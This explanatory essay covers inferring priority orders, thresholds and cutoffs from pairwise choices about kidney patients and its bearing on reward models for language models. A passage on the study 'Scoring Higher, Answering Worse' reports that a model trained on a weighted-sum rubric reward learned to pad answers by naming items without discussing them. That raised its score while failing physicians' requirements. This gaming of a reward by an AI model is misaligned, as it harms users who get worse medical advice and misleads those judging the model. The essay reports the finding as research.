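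As the dispute over the priority heuristic showed, majority choices can form a cycle even if every individual's preferences are transitive. This can happen when one third of people put life years first, one third waiting time, and one third dependents.

| Patient | Life years gained | Years waited | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| N | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| P | 10 | 4 | 2 |

M beats N on life years and dependents, N beats P on life years and waiting, and P beats M on waiting and dependents. The winner of each pair gets two thirds of the votes, so the group's preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that three people with different preferences are enough to create such a cycle. As with one person's cycle, no reward model can represent it, and Bradley–Terry gives the three patients equal scores if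 all pairs appear equally often.

We can't tell from the pooled answers where the cycle came from. A population in which everyone had the same cyclic preference and made mistakes a third of the time would produce the same percentages. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise choices from a mixed population aren't enough to identify the mixture of preferences behind them. Keeping each person's answers separate would help, because someone with a strict priority gives consistent answers when the survey repeats a pair.

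### A simulation of forced choices

The people in the examples so far used a priority or threshold rule for every answer. Flanigan and Si simulated a milder case, in which a person has an additive utility but uses a priority rule when undecided. The options have five attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the five weights add up to 1. Flanigan and Si repeated the simulation with 40 randomly drawn sets of true weights.

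The simulated person is undecided when the differences between the options matter too little (their weighted sizes add up to less than 0.25) or when the two sides are nearly balanced (one option's net advantage is less than a quarter of that total). The person must still answer, so they follow a strict priority order, from the attribute with the largest weight to the one with the smallest.

In a version with two attributes, suppose the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The first option leads by 0.4 on the first attribute, which is worth 0.24 points, and the second leads by 0.7 on the second attribute, which is worth 0.28. The net difference of 0.04 is less than a quarter of the total of 0.52, so the person is undecided and always chooses the first option. With the level of consistency that Flanigan and Si assumed, a Bradley–Terry learner assigns that choice a probability of only 40%. It can fit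 the extra choices most easily by raising the weight on the first attribute above its true value.

In the full simulation, the program overweighted the most important attribute by 0.13 on average, and overweighted it in 38 of the 40 runs. Flanigan and Si compared this way of settling undecided pairs with two others, tossing a coin and choosing the option more similar to oneself. They measured the loss as regret, the difference in true utility between the best option and the one the learned weights select.

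| How the person settles undecided pairs | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important attribute | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

Flanigan and Si measured average regret by generating 300 decisions with five random options each and dividing the total loss by the total range between the best and worst options. They measured worst-case regret by searching all possible options for the largest loss and dividing it by the largest possible range.

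The two-attribute version also shows why the average loss can be so much smaller than the worst case. Suppose the program learns weights of 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. For most random pairs, both sets of weights favour the same option. But if one option leads by 0.38 on the first attribute and the other leads by the full 1.0 on the second, the learned weights favour the first option by 0.277 to 0.270, while the true weights favour the second by 0.400 to 0.228. Choosing the first option loses 0.17, or 17% of the largest possible range. Such a large loss requires an extreme difference on the attribute that the program undervalues, and random options rarely differ that much.

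Answering by coin toss leads to lower average regret than the priority rule but higher worst-case regret. Flanigan and Si explain that the priority rule makes the program overweight an attribute that is in fact important, so even its bad choices tend to have some merit. Random answers can make the weights wrong in any direction, and the worst-case regret reflects the most damaging of these errors.

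The simulation always uses an additive true utility and applies a priority rule only to the undecided answers, so it does not show what happens when a person's values are themselves lexicographic. Calculating regret involves weighing a loss on one attribute against a gain on another, which a person with a strict priority would refuse to do. The 1.1% is therefore the regret from misreading some of the answers of a person who does make trade-offs. It also depends on drawing every attribute independently and evenly across its range, and real patients' attributes may not be distributed that way.

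### Ordinary choices and unusual ones

The low average regret supports the usual defence of additive models, that they predict ordinary choices well even if people don't add anything up. One reason is that the attributes often favour the same option, and then the exact weights don't matter. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) similarly assumes that better language model responses tend to improve on several attributes together, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The reward model it describes has a separate score for each attribute and one for overall preference. The kidney data also give the defence some support. For one participant whose fitted rule was clearly not linear, a linear model predicted only slightly fewer answers correctly than that rule did.

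This is a good defence if the aim is to predict more answers to the same kind of question, but it is weaker if the questions change. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four. The model trained on that dataset ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, while the others scored between 74% and 78%. The researchers attribute the differences partly to how well each dataset covered the variations in the test pairs. The correct answers came from another reward model, so the experiment measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

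Optimisation can lead to a score being applied to cases unlike those it was learned from. An allocation program must choose among the patients on the waiting list, who may resemble those in the survey. A language model trained to maximise a score writes its own responses, so it can move towards whatever the score overvalues, including responses that nobody compared. The score's average error on ordinary cases is then a poor guide to its error on the responses the model writes.

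*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this with medical questions. A second model checked each response against a list of requirements, and the reward was a weighted sum of the requirements the response met. The researchers then judged the responses on separate requirements, written by physicians and not used in training, such as clearly telling someone to seek emergency care.

| Model with 4 billion parameters | Score on the kind of list used in training | Score on the physicians' requirements |
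|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups of requirements | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the weighted sum wrote answers four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' requirements for that case. The researchers could see the incentive before training, because naming a relevant item in an answer without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

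In the last row of the table, a group of requirements earned points only if the response met all of them and avoided a specified failure. The rule is conjunctive within each group, but a high score on one group can still make up for failing another. The new method also rewrote the requirements, but grouping them without rewriting them recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' requirements. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. These results are good evidence that adding up the requirements caused part of the loss.

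Training on a weighted sum did not do damage in every domain. For creative writing and general dialogue, two judge models that saw no list of requirements preferred the trained model to the untrained one. For medicine, a model applied the physicians' requirements, so the scores are not clinicians' own judgments. The weights also came from a written list rather than from pairwise choices. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a system optimises a sum in which minor advantages make up for a serious failure, but not how often a sum learned from comparisons has that flaw.

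Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, restrict compensation in a different way for a model that answers questions about images. They label some requirements essential, and a response that fails any of these, or only partly meets two or more, gets no reward, however well it does on the rest. The other responses are rewarded with a weighted sum of their individual scores. Across three sets of training data, the complete method raised the average benchmark score by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only verifiably correct answers. Yu and colleagues also changed how they checked and scaled the individual scores, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the cutoff.

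## Methods for recovering the rule

An additive utility can misrepresent people who follow priorities or thresholds, so researchers have built programs that fit such rules directly. Some search for a priority order, some estimate how small a difference must be for a person to ignore it, and some learn a separate curve for each attribute. A survey can also collect more than forced choices, for example by letting people say they are undecided.

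### Searching for a priority order

Suppose a person follows a strict priority order without mistakes. We know that they prefer more of every attribute, but not which attribute comes first. A greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking next step and never goes back, can find an order that fits all their choices:

1. Find an attribute that never favours a rejected patient, and put it next in the order.
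2. Remove every pair in which the patients differ on that attribute, since it has decided those pairs.
3. Repeat with the remaining attributes and pairs.

The table shows which patient each attribute favours in five choices.

| Choice | Life years gained | Years waited | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejected | Chosen | Rejected |
| 2 | Chosen | Tie | Rejected |
| 3 | Rejected | Chosen | Chosen |
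| 4 | Tie | Tie | Chosen |
| 5 | Chosen | Chosen | Rejected |

Life years favour the rejected patient in choices 1 and 3, and dependents favour the rejected patient in choices 1, 2 and 5. Waiting never favours the rejected patient, so it goes first and decides choices 1, 3 and 5. Life years don't favour the rejected patient in either of the remaining choices, 2 and 4, so they go second and decide choice 2. Dependents go last and decide choice 4.

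The algorithm never needs to undo a pick. If some order fits all the choices, the first attribute in that order never favours a rejected patient, so there is always an attribute to pick. Any attribute that never favours a rejected patient is safe to pick, even if the person doesn't put it first, because moving it to the front of an order that fits produces another order that fits. The moved attribute decides some pairs correctly, and the other attributes decide the remaining pairs as before.

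If no attribute passes at some step, no strict priority order fits the data. If several pass, more than one order fits. Without choice 2, for example, we could not tell whether life years come before dependents. Even a unique order doesn't prove that the person refuses to trade one attribute for another, because steep weights can produce the same choices, as they did in the 28-pair example.

Hüyük and colleagues, whose own method appears below, describe a more flexible family of rules called lexicographic preference trees, in which the next attribute a person considers can depend on the options' values for the previous one. For example, a person might compare waiting times if both patients would gain 20 years, but numbers of dependents if both would gain 5.

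### Why mistakes make the search hard

A single mistake in the data can leave no attribute that passes. The natural goal is then to find the order that gets the fewest choices wrong, which is much harder.

Suppose the patients in every pair differ on exactly two attributes, one favouring each patient. Each choice then ranks one attribute above the other, and the best order contradicts the fewest choices. If we draw each choice as an arrow between the two attributes, the task is to remove as few arrows as possible so that no cycle remains. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only as a power of its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Schmitt and Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the best order for a lexicographic rule is also NP-complete.

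A greedy algorithm, which picks the attribute with the best record at each step, is fast but can go wrong. Suppose in 20 pairs both patients have waited equally long, and the person always chooses the one who would gain more life years. In five other pairs, one patient would gain more life years and the other has waited longer, and the person chooses the one who has waited longer in four of them. Life years favour the chosen patient in 21 of 25 pairs, or 84%, and waiting time does so in four of the five pairs where it differs, or 80%. The algorithm therefore puts life years first and gets four choices wrong, while putting waiting time first would get only one wrong.

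With few attributes, a computer can try every order. For longer lists, it can use dynamic programming, as Yee and colleagues did in 2007 to infer consumers' rules. The pairs still undecided at any step depend on which attributes have already been used, but not on their order, so a program can find the best order for each set of attributes and extend it one attribute at a time. With 20 attributes, it considers about a million sets instead of more than two billion billion orders. Kidney surveys usually describe patients by four to six attributes, so the search is easy. The greater difficulty is that each person answers few questions.

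### Who gets the life jacket?

In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues tested priority orders on moral choices. They asked 673 people to imagine a plane about to crash with only one life jacket left. The descriptions gave each passenger's age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of survival without the jacket, and how much the jacket would raise that chance. People ranked two, three or four passengers at a time, which gave 30 pairwise comparisons per person.

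The program also had to learn whether a person preferred higher or lower levels of each attribute, such as older or younger passengers. Seven attributes have 5,040 possible orders, and with two directions for each attribute there are 645,120 rules. When Mohsin and colleagues searched all the rules, the best one for each person matched an average of 80% of that person's comparisons.

They also tried a faster method that picks each attribute and its direction at random, favoring those with better records, and keeps the best result from several runs. The randomness helps avoid the error in the 25-pair example. If the program must also learn the directions in that example, each run has a 40% chance of putting longer waits first and then finding the better order, so ten runs will almost certainly find it at least once.

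The table compares this method with others. Mohsin and colleagues measured accuracy on new comparisons by repeatedly fitting each model to four fifths of a person's comparisons and testing it on the rest.

| Method | Comparisons used for fitting | New comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | 78% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 79% | 64% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 64% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 84% | 65% |
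| Neural network, two hidden layers | 90% | 64% |

Mohsin and colleagues take the 80% fit as a sign that people may really have such priorities, since a coin toss would match only 50%. But a search through so many rules will find one that fits some of the chance patterns in 30 answers. The faster method beat a coin toss by 28 percentage points on the comparisons used for fitting and by only 12 on new ones. The other methods also did much worse on new comparisons, where they were within three points of the priority order. The experiment shows that a rule people can easily understand predicts about as well as a neural network when there are few data, but it doesn't show which rule people used.

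Participants also rated the importance of each attribute from 0 to 10. Mohsin and colleagues turned these ratings into priority orders and chose the directions by trying every combination. The resulting rules matched 65% of comparisons, against 80% for the best order found by searching, and they conclude that learning from choices works better than asking for ratings. The 62% on new data is a more relevant comparison than the 80%, because the search used the same answers it was trying to match. By that comparison, the ratings look about as useful as the choices, although choosing the directions may have raised the ratings' score a little.

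### Priorities with tolerances

A priority order with no thresholds treats even a one-day difference in life years as decisive. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, propose a model that allows for difference thresholds and mistakes. It gives each option several scores, called rewards, and compares them in order of priority. A reward can be a single attribute or a combination that the program learns. The probability that option x is significantly better than y on reward i is

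P(x better on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ × (rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))).

Here εᵢ is the difference threshold, and αᵢ measures how consistently the person applies it. The same formula with x and y exchanged gives the probability that y is significantly better, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With two rewards,

P(x over y) = P(x better on 1) + P(tie on 1) × P(x better on 2).

Each further reward adds a term that applies only if all the earlier rewards tie. With a single reward and a threshold of zero, the model is Bradley–Terry.

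It can also reproduce the cycle from the kidney example, which no single score can. Patient A would gain 10 years and has waited 6, B would gain 13 and has waited 4, and C would gain 16 and has waited 2. Suppose life years come first with a threshold of 5, waiting comes second with a threshold of zero, and both values of α are 2. A beats B 96% of the time, because life years tie with probability 0.98 and A then wins on waiting with probability 0.98. B beats C equally often. C beats A 88% of the time, which is the probability that C is significantly better on life years.

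These probabilities change smoothly with the thresholds and the weights inside each reward, so the program can improve the thresholds and weights together in small steps, without searching through separate priority orders. However, these steps can lead to a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

### From simulated tumours to real livers

To test the method, Hüyük and colleagues simulated cancer treatments and an expert who compared them in pairs. The expert wanted the patient's average white blood cell count to be at least 5, and beyond that cared only about shrinking the tumour. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, the method predicted 92.4% of new ones correctly, compared with 89.1% for a standard method that learns a single score.

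This three-point advantage may not come entirely from the priority order. The program's rewards could level off above some value, as the expert's concern for blood cells did, while the single score had to be linear. The two-reward method's accuracy also varied more across the five runs, with an uncertainty of 2.7 percentage points against 0.6, perhaps because it sometimes settled on a poor solution. When the simulated expert instead used a weighted sum, the two methods were 96.9% and 97.0% accurate, so with 1,000 comparisons, allowing for a priority that didn't exist made little difference to accuracy.

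Hüyük and colleagues also analysed US liver transplants from 2019. They counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over every other patient who could have received that liver. This produced about 2.45 million comparisons among 4,070 patients. They described each patient by need, based on how soon the patient was expected to die without a transplant, and by benefit, the extra days of life expected from a transplant.

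The single score made one day of need worth 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. The model with two rewards based the first almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit. Its threshold for need was about 65 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that when the difference in need exceeds this threshold, the patient with greater need is guaranteed the organ, regardless of benefit.

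The fitted probabilities imply a weaker priority for need. If one patient's need is greater by 100 days, that difference is decisive with probability 0.62 in the model, so the other patient could still be preferred about 38% of the time if their benefit were large enough. A priority for need fits how the system worked, since it offered livers to the sickest patients first, and doctors could decline an offer and wait for a more suitable liver. But the data describe the outcome of a whole system, including medical compatibility, rather than one person's values.

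The method can't determine a threshold if every difference in the survey exceeds it. Priorities low in the order are also hard to learn because they rarely affect the choice. In a simulation with ten rewards and 10,000 comparisons, predictions stopped improving after the program had learned seven of the rewards.

### A learned curve for each attribute

Cousins and colleagues base their model on the cutoffs and other simplifications that people described in the kidney interviews. In the model, a person first edits each attribute, for example by treating all numbers of dependents above zero as the same, and then combines the edited values. The program learns the editing functions from the person's choices, but the rule for combining the edited values is fixed. In the versions they fitted, this rule amounts to adding up the values and comparing the totals.

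Their theorem derives this kind of model from four conditions on choice probabilities:

- The order in which the two options appear makes no difference.
- The probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z determine the probability of choosing x over z, and small changes in the first two cause only small changes in the third.
- For any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some other option exists against which it wins with that probability.
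- The effect of changing two attributes together follows from the effects of changing each alone.

Together, the first three conditions imply that every option has a single score, and that the difference between two options' scores determines the probability of choosing one over the other. The fourth splits the score into one term per attribute. Cousins and colleagues point out that their second condition doesn't assume a score or global transitivity. However, it implies both when combined with the first and third.

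This excludes a person whose difference threshold leads to a cycle. If the person makes a mistake in 10% of pairs, they choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 10% of the time. Now take three patients who would all gain 10 years and have waited 6, 4 and 2 years. The same person chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the first over the third, each 90% of the time. The first two probabilities are the same in both cases but the third differs, so the first two can't determine the third.

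A cutoff on the level of an attribute causes no such problem, because the program can learn a step. In an extended version, the curve for one attribute may depend on the level of another. This version can represent the conjunctive rule about life years and waiting by adding points for a gain of at least five years only if the patient has waited at least three. But it still scores each patient separately, so it cannot represent the judgment that two patients' waits are too close to matter, which some of the kidney interviewees expressed. It can still predict such a person's choices if they do not form a cycle, but the fitted curves would not show the threshold.

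### What equal accuracy shows

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on two kidney studies, with 15 and 40 participants who had answered an average of more than 300 questions each. They also simulated five people who followed rules like those from the interviews and gave 1,000 answers each. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
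|---|---|---|---|
| Learned curves, fitted to choice probabilities | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Learned curves, fitted to the choices alone | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the learned curves were at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. Such similar accuracy gives us no reason to prefer the curves, though one model may still describe people's reasoning better than the other.

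The design of the studies made a difference between models hard to find. Every attribute in Study One had only three levels, such as zero, one or two dependents, so a curve could differ from a straight line only in where it placed the middle level. A person who treats one and two dependents alike would answer many of the questions as a linear model does. People's inconsistent answers to the same pair also limit how accurate any model can be.

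The simulated people are more informative because we know their rules. One of them gave one point each for having any dependents, a wait of more than six years, and the larger gain in life years. The learned curves jumped at the first dependent and at six years. Logistic regression fitted straight lines to both, but its predictions were 74% accurate, against 76% for the learned curves, so a model can get the rule clearly wrong and lose very little accuracy.

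Learned curves predicted four of the five simulated people better than the models Cousins and colleagues compared them with. The exception was a person who counted how many attributes favoured each patient. Like a difference threshold, this rule compares the patients one attribute at a time. It can also produce a cycle, as majority voting can, when each of three patients beats the next on two of three attributes. A model that scores each patient separately cannot represent such a cycle, whatever the shape of its curves.

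To test whether a model is faithful to someone's reasoning, we would need cases where its predictions differ from those of other models. A program could learn from choices between patients with up to two dependents, then predict the choice between a patient with one and a patient with five who has waited slightly less. A model that treats the effect of dependents as a step and one that treats it as a straight line could give opposite answers. Researchers could also show people the curves fitted to their choices and ask whether they recognise them. Cousins and colleagues say that such studies with users are still needed.

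### Letting people say they are undecided

Flanigan and Si's simulation showed that forcing people to choose when they are torn can distort the learned weights. They suggest letting people report their indecision instead.

Such a report can say more about a trade-off than a choice does. Suppose patient A would gain five more life years, patient B has waited ten years longer, and they are otherwise the same. If a person who weighs attributes chooses A, we learn only that they probably value a life year at more than two years of waiting. Now suppose they say they are torn, and we know that they are torn whenever one side's net advantage is less than a quarter of the two advantages added together. If r is the value of a life year in years of waiting, then

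|5r − 10| < (5r + 10) / 4,

so r lies between 1.2 and 3.3. The report limits the exchange rate from both sides.

Flanigan and Si compared several programs after up to 100 questions each. One used only forced choices, another discarded questions that people couldn't decide, and others learned from the reports of indecision. Using the reports could considerably reduce the number of questions needed, even if the person didn't say whether they were torn or thought the difference unimportant. The simulation favoured this method, because each program that used the reports had a correct model of when people would report indecision. Real people might also say they are undecided to avoid an unpleasant choice. They do seem willing to use the option, since participants often chose it in kidney experiments by McElfresh and colleagues, which Flanigan and Si cite.

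Reports of indecision could also reveal a difference threshold, even if a person's choices never form a cycle. Suppose patients differ only in life years, and a person says that 10 and 13 years are as good as equal, and that 13 and 16 are too, but prefers 16 to 10. We would expect this pattern from a difference threshold, but not from sorting life years into bands, because ties within bands are transitive. If we forced the person to choose, they might pick the larger number every time, since nothing else distinguishes the patients, and we would not detect the threshold.

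### Reasons, missing numbers and response times

Some values can't be learned from choices between two patients. Suppose someone wants the allocation system as a whole to give a fair share of kidneys to each ethnic group. Whether patient A should get this kidney then depends on who gets the others. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, and prove that the most extreme of them can't be detected from answers about single cases. They propose first asking people to state their priorities, in writing or through structured questions, and then using them to interpret the comparisons.

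Stated reasons can also help with simpler rules. If a person says that only the first dependent matters, a program can add that rule to its list of candidates and look for pairs that test it. This is safer than assuming the statement is correct, since people sometimes describe their own choices inaccurately.

With matching questions, respondents can state an exchange rate directly or say that they won't trade. For someone who gives strict priority to life years, no wait is long enough to make up for five lost years, so they can't name one. But a refusal to answer may also be a protest against the question. In the prominence studies, the answers people did give often implied a different exchange rate from the one they used in choosing.

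Response times are easy to record in an online survey. In a drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, so they usually take longer when the two options are close. Cousins and colleagues tested such a model. It predicted 89% of choices in Study One and 88% in Study Two, no better than logistic regression, which ignored response times.

Response times might be more useful for telling rules apart than for predicting choices. Someone who gives strict priority to life years can decide on that attribute alone if the patients differ on it, but has to consider a second attribute if they tie. This person should therefore be slower when life years tie, even if the patients' waiting times make the choice obvious. Someone who adds up all the attributes has about the same amount to calculate either way. The comparison between models did not test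 this prediction, and pauses and distractions at home would make it harder to test.

### Choosing the next question

Whatever kind of answer a survey collects, it can learn faster by asking questions on which the candidate rules disagree. Suppose a program thinks it equally likely that a person has a strict priority for life years, with mistakes in 10% of pairs, or uses the weights from the first example, 0.4 per life year and 0.2 per year of waiting. It could ask about one of two pairs:

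| Pair | Chance of choosing the larger gain under the priority rule | Under the weighted sum | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 15 years, wait of 2, no dependents, against gain of 10, wait of 6, two dependents | 90% | 73% | 0.04 bits |
| Gain of 11 years, wait of 2, against gain of 10, wait of 12, no dependents in either case | 90% | 17% | 0.44 bits |

One bit would settle the question. The second pair is expected to provide about twelve times as much information as the first, because the two rules make nearly opposite predictions for it.

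Flanigan and Si use this measure to choose questions in their simulations. In each round, the program draws 50 random pairs and selects the one with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights.

The program chooses pairs on which its candidate rules disagree, so its questions depend on which rules it considers. If it assumes a linear utility in which more dependents are better, every set of weights favours a patient with four dependents over an otherwise identical patient with one, and the program may never ask about that pair. Yet someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents would find the two patients equal, and their answer would be evidence against the whole model. A program that asks only about close trade-offs between life years and dependents could assign high confidence to an exchange rate that the person doesn't have.

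In a 2024 study of active learning, Keswani and colleagues examined this risk by simulating people whose preferences changed over time, who answered inconsistently, or whose rule the learner's model could not represent. In some of these cases, active learning did the same as or worse than asking random questions. It still worked when the changes and mistakes were small and the model came close to the person's rule.

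One safeguard is to include priority orders, difference thresholds and cutoffs among the candidate rules from the start, so that the program searches for pairs on which these rules predict different choices. Another is to choose some questions at random and leave their answers out of the fitting. If the program predicts those answers much less accurately than it estimated it would, all of its candidate rules may be wrong.

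## Whether the rule expresses a value or saves effort

Suppose a program has recovered a person's rule for choosing between kidney patients, a strict priority order with life years first, then waiting time, then dependents. There is a simple argument that a system allocating kidneys on this person's behalf should follow the same rule:

1. The person chooses by this rule.
2. The way a person chooses shows what they value.
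3. A system aligned with a person should act on what that person values.
4. So the system should follow the rule.

Other rules often fit the same answers, and people sometimes change their answers, so it can be hard to tell whether a person chooses by this rule. Even if they do, it is harder to show that the rule expresses a value, because people may also put one attribute first to save effort.

### Priorities that people defend

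Some people can explain why they give one thing strict priority. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls put two principles of justice in what he called a lexical order. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, and the second concerns social and economic inequalities. Under reasonably favourable conditions, a society may not give some citizens fewer basic liberties in return for any gain in wealth. Rawls defended this priority at length, so he was not using it to save effort.

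Rawls also explained that a principle can come first only if it can be satisfied completely, because otherwise the principles below it will never take effect. A society can secure equal liberties and then turn to inequality, but it can never finish maximising total welfare. By this standard, "more life years first" is a poor top rule, because one patient would nearly always gain slightly more than the other. "At least five life years first" is better, since many patients reach that cutoff and the choice between them can then depend on the other attributes.

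Psychologists have found similar attitudes in surveys. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) describe values that people refuse to trade off against others, particularly economic ones. They suggest these values express absolute rules about actions rather than about consequences. For example, someone may think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would not affect any forest. It is unclear how a system should copy such a rule, because a rule about what its holder must not do may not apply to a machine acting for them.

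According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, people with protected values act as if those values had infinite utility, and it isn't clear that this idea is coherent. If every gain in life years had infinite utility, for instance, gains of 10 and 15 years would count as equal. A lexicographic order avoids this problem because it still ranks 15 years above 10.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to compare with ordinary ones. They asked 228 people to judge a fictional hospital manager. In one version, the manager could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. Tetlock and colleagues call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. In the other version, two boys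 needed the only available liver, which made the choice a tragic trade-off between two sacred values.

Participants read that the manager had decided either quickly and easily or after long thought. For the taboo trade-off, long thought raised their average outrage from 3.2 to 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. For the tragic trade-off, it lowered outrage from 4.4 to 3.2. Even when the manager spent the money on the boy, people were more outraged if he had hesitated.

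These reactions are hard to explain if people refuse trade-offs only to save effort, because they would then have no reason to object when someone else weighs the options. Tetlock and colleagues add that people compare unlike things whenever they go shopping and feel no shame about it. But a choice between two kidney patients resembles the tragic trade-off, where participants approved of long thought. So although the experiment is good evidence that people sincerely refuse some trade-offs, it is weak evidence that they refuse to trade life years for waiting time.

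Protected values can also make choices more stable. People often change their answers when a researcher describes the same outcomes differently, which is called a framing effect. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found clear framing effects in participants with few protected values but none in those with strong ones. Firm commitments could explain this stability, but so could a simple habit.

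### Absolutes that give way

Under a strict priority, even the slightest chance of a gain on the top attribute overrides everything else. Suppose two patients would each gain 10 life years, but the first has waited 1 year and the second 20. A new drug would give the first patient a one-in-a-million chance of one extra year. That chance is worth about 32 seconds of life on average, yet someone with a strict priority for expected life years must now choose the first patient. Over a million such decisions, the rule would add about one year of life in total, and the patients passed over would have waited a combined 19 million years longer than those chosen.

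A difference threshold would prevent this, but the person would then no longer be giving life years strict priority. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, also point out that a policy turns a probability into a frequency. If a certain kind of decision carries a 10% chance of wiping out a species, repeating it many times will almost certainly wipe out some species. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify losing a species should therefore reject the policy.

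To see whether people apply their absolutes this way, Baron and Leshner asked 49 people about a new genetically engineered wheat. It had a possible benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and a possible harm, such as fatal allergic reactions or the extinction of a wild plant. Participants said how likely they were to approve the wheat at different probabilities of benefit and harm. For each combination of benefit and harm, they also said whether they would accept any risk of harm at all. In the table, "protected value" means that they would accept no risk.

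| Chance of harm | No protected value, benefit certain | Protected value, benefit certain | Protected value, 10% chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% approved | 43% approved | 13% approved |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% | 1% |

People who had ruled out any risk still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the risk was smallest. Approval fell to 13% when the chance of benefit was 10%, which suggests that at least some of these people were weighing benefit against harm. If they had simply treated a risk of one in 10 million as zero, a possibility Baron and Leshner acknowledge, a 10% chance of benefit should have been enough. Still, people did not approve the wheat in more than half of the cases even at the most favourable odds, so the rule against any risk often held.

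In another experiment, 52 people judged harms that varied in probability and in number, from one occurrence to 125. If a value is absolute, the number of occurrences should make no difference. But people were less willing to accept harms with more occurrences, and Baron and Leshner found no significant difference in this effect between protected values and others.

People also give up some absolutes when they think about them. Baron and Leshner asked 63 people whether any benefit could justify harms such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Some participants then tried to think of such a benefit for half of the harms. Their share of absolute answers, that no benefit could justify the harm, fell from 48% to 34% for those harms and barely changed for the rest. The instructions suggested that such benefits might exist, so some people may have changed their answers to comply. Even so,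 people who thought of an exception to their own absolute answer withdrew that answer only about half the time.

A strict priority order can protect only the top attribute absolutely, because any lower attribute must give way to a higher one. But people often treat several values as protected. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being the US president and deciding on cuts to ten programmes, and the 32 people in the main analysis treated an average of 5.5 programmes as protected. When two protected programmes conflicted, these people usually didn't think it wrong to cut either. Many people who say that nothing could outweigh a value may therefore mean that it matters a great deal, or may have no particular conflict in mind.

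### What a shortcut would approximate

The person with the kidney rule may also stop at life years because weighing every attribute takes effort. Suppose patient A would gain 15 life years, has waited 2 years and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 10 life years, has waited 12 years and has 2 dependents. The person compares 15 with 10 and chooses A. But if the weights from the first example, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, express what the person values, B is the better choice by 6.6 points to 6.4. A system can add up the points instantly, so it would serve this person better by choosing B than by copying a rule the person used only to save effort.

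Such a shortcut can be sensible for a person, who may reasonably accept a small loss to avoid arithmetic, but not for a system, which has no need to avoid it. With three yes/no attributes there are 28 possible pairs of different patients. If the true weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a strict priority order gets only one pair wrong, by choosing a patient with only a large gain over one with a long wait and dependents. That error loses 0.20 points on a scale where the worst patient scores 0 and the best scores 1, so the average loss over all 28 pairs is 0.007 points. The whole loss falls on patients with a long wait and dependents.

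However, a system can't replace the shortcut with better trade-offs without the sizes of the weights, and choices made by a strict priority order show only how the weights rank. With weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, the person would use the same shortcut and make the same choices, but B would be the better choice only if B had waited more than 21 years.

The person may have no exchange rate to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons instead of starting with a complete set. The prominence effect fits this view, since people's answers in matching tasks can imply a different rate from their choices. If the person has never settled how many years of waiting are worth a year of life, a system that overrules them in favour of B is making that decision for them, not correcting a mistake.

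Still, people can construct preferences well or badly. Baron and Leshner compare values to concepts, and note that someone may agree that all apples are red without thinking of exceptions. A researcher could show a participant the choice between A and B, point out the ten extra years of waiting that the rule ignores, and ask whether they still want A. If they do, we have better reason to treat the priority as a value. If they switch, the rule was probably a shortcut or a generalisation they hadn't thought through. The question might change what the participant thinks, so researchers should ask it in several ways.

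### Different values behind the same choices

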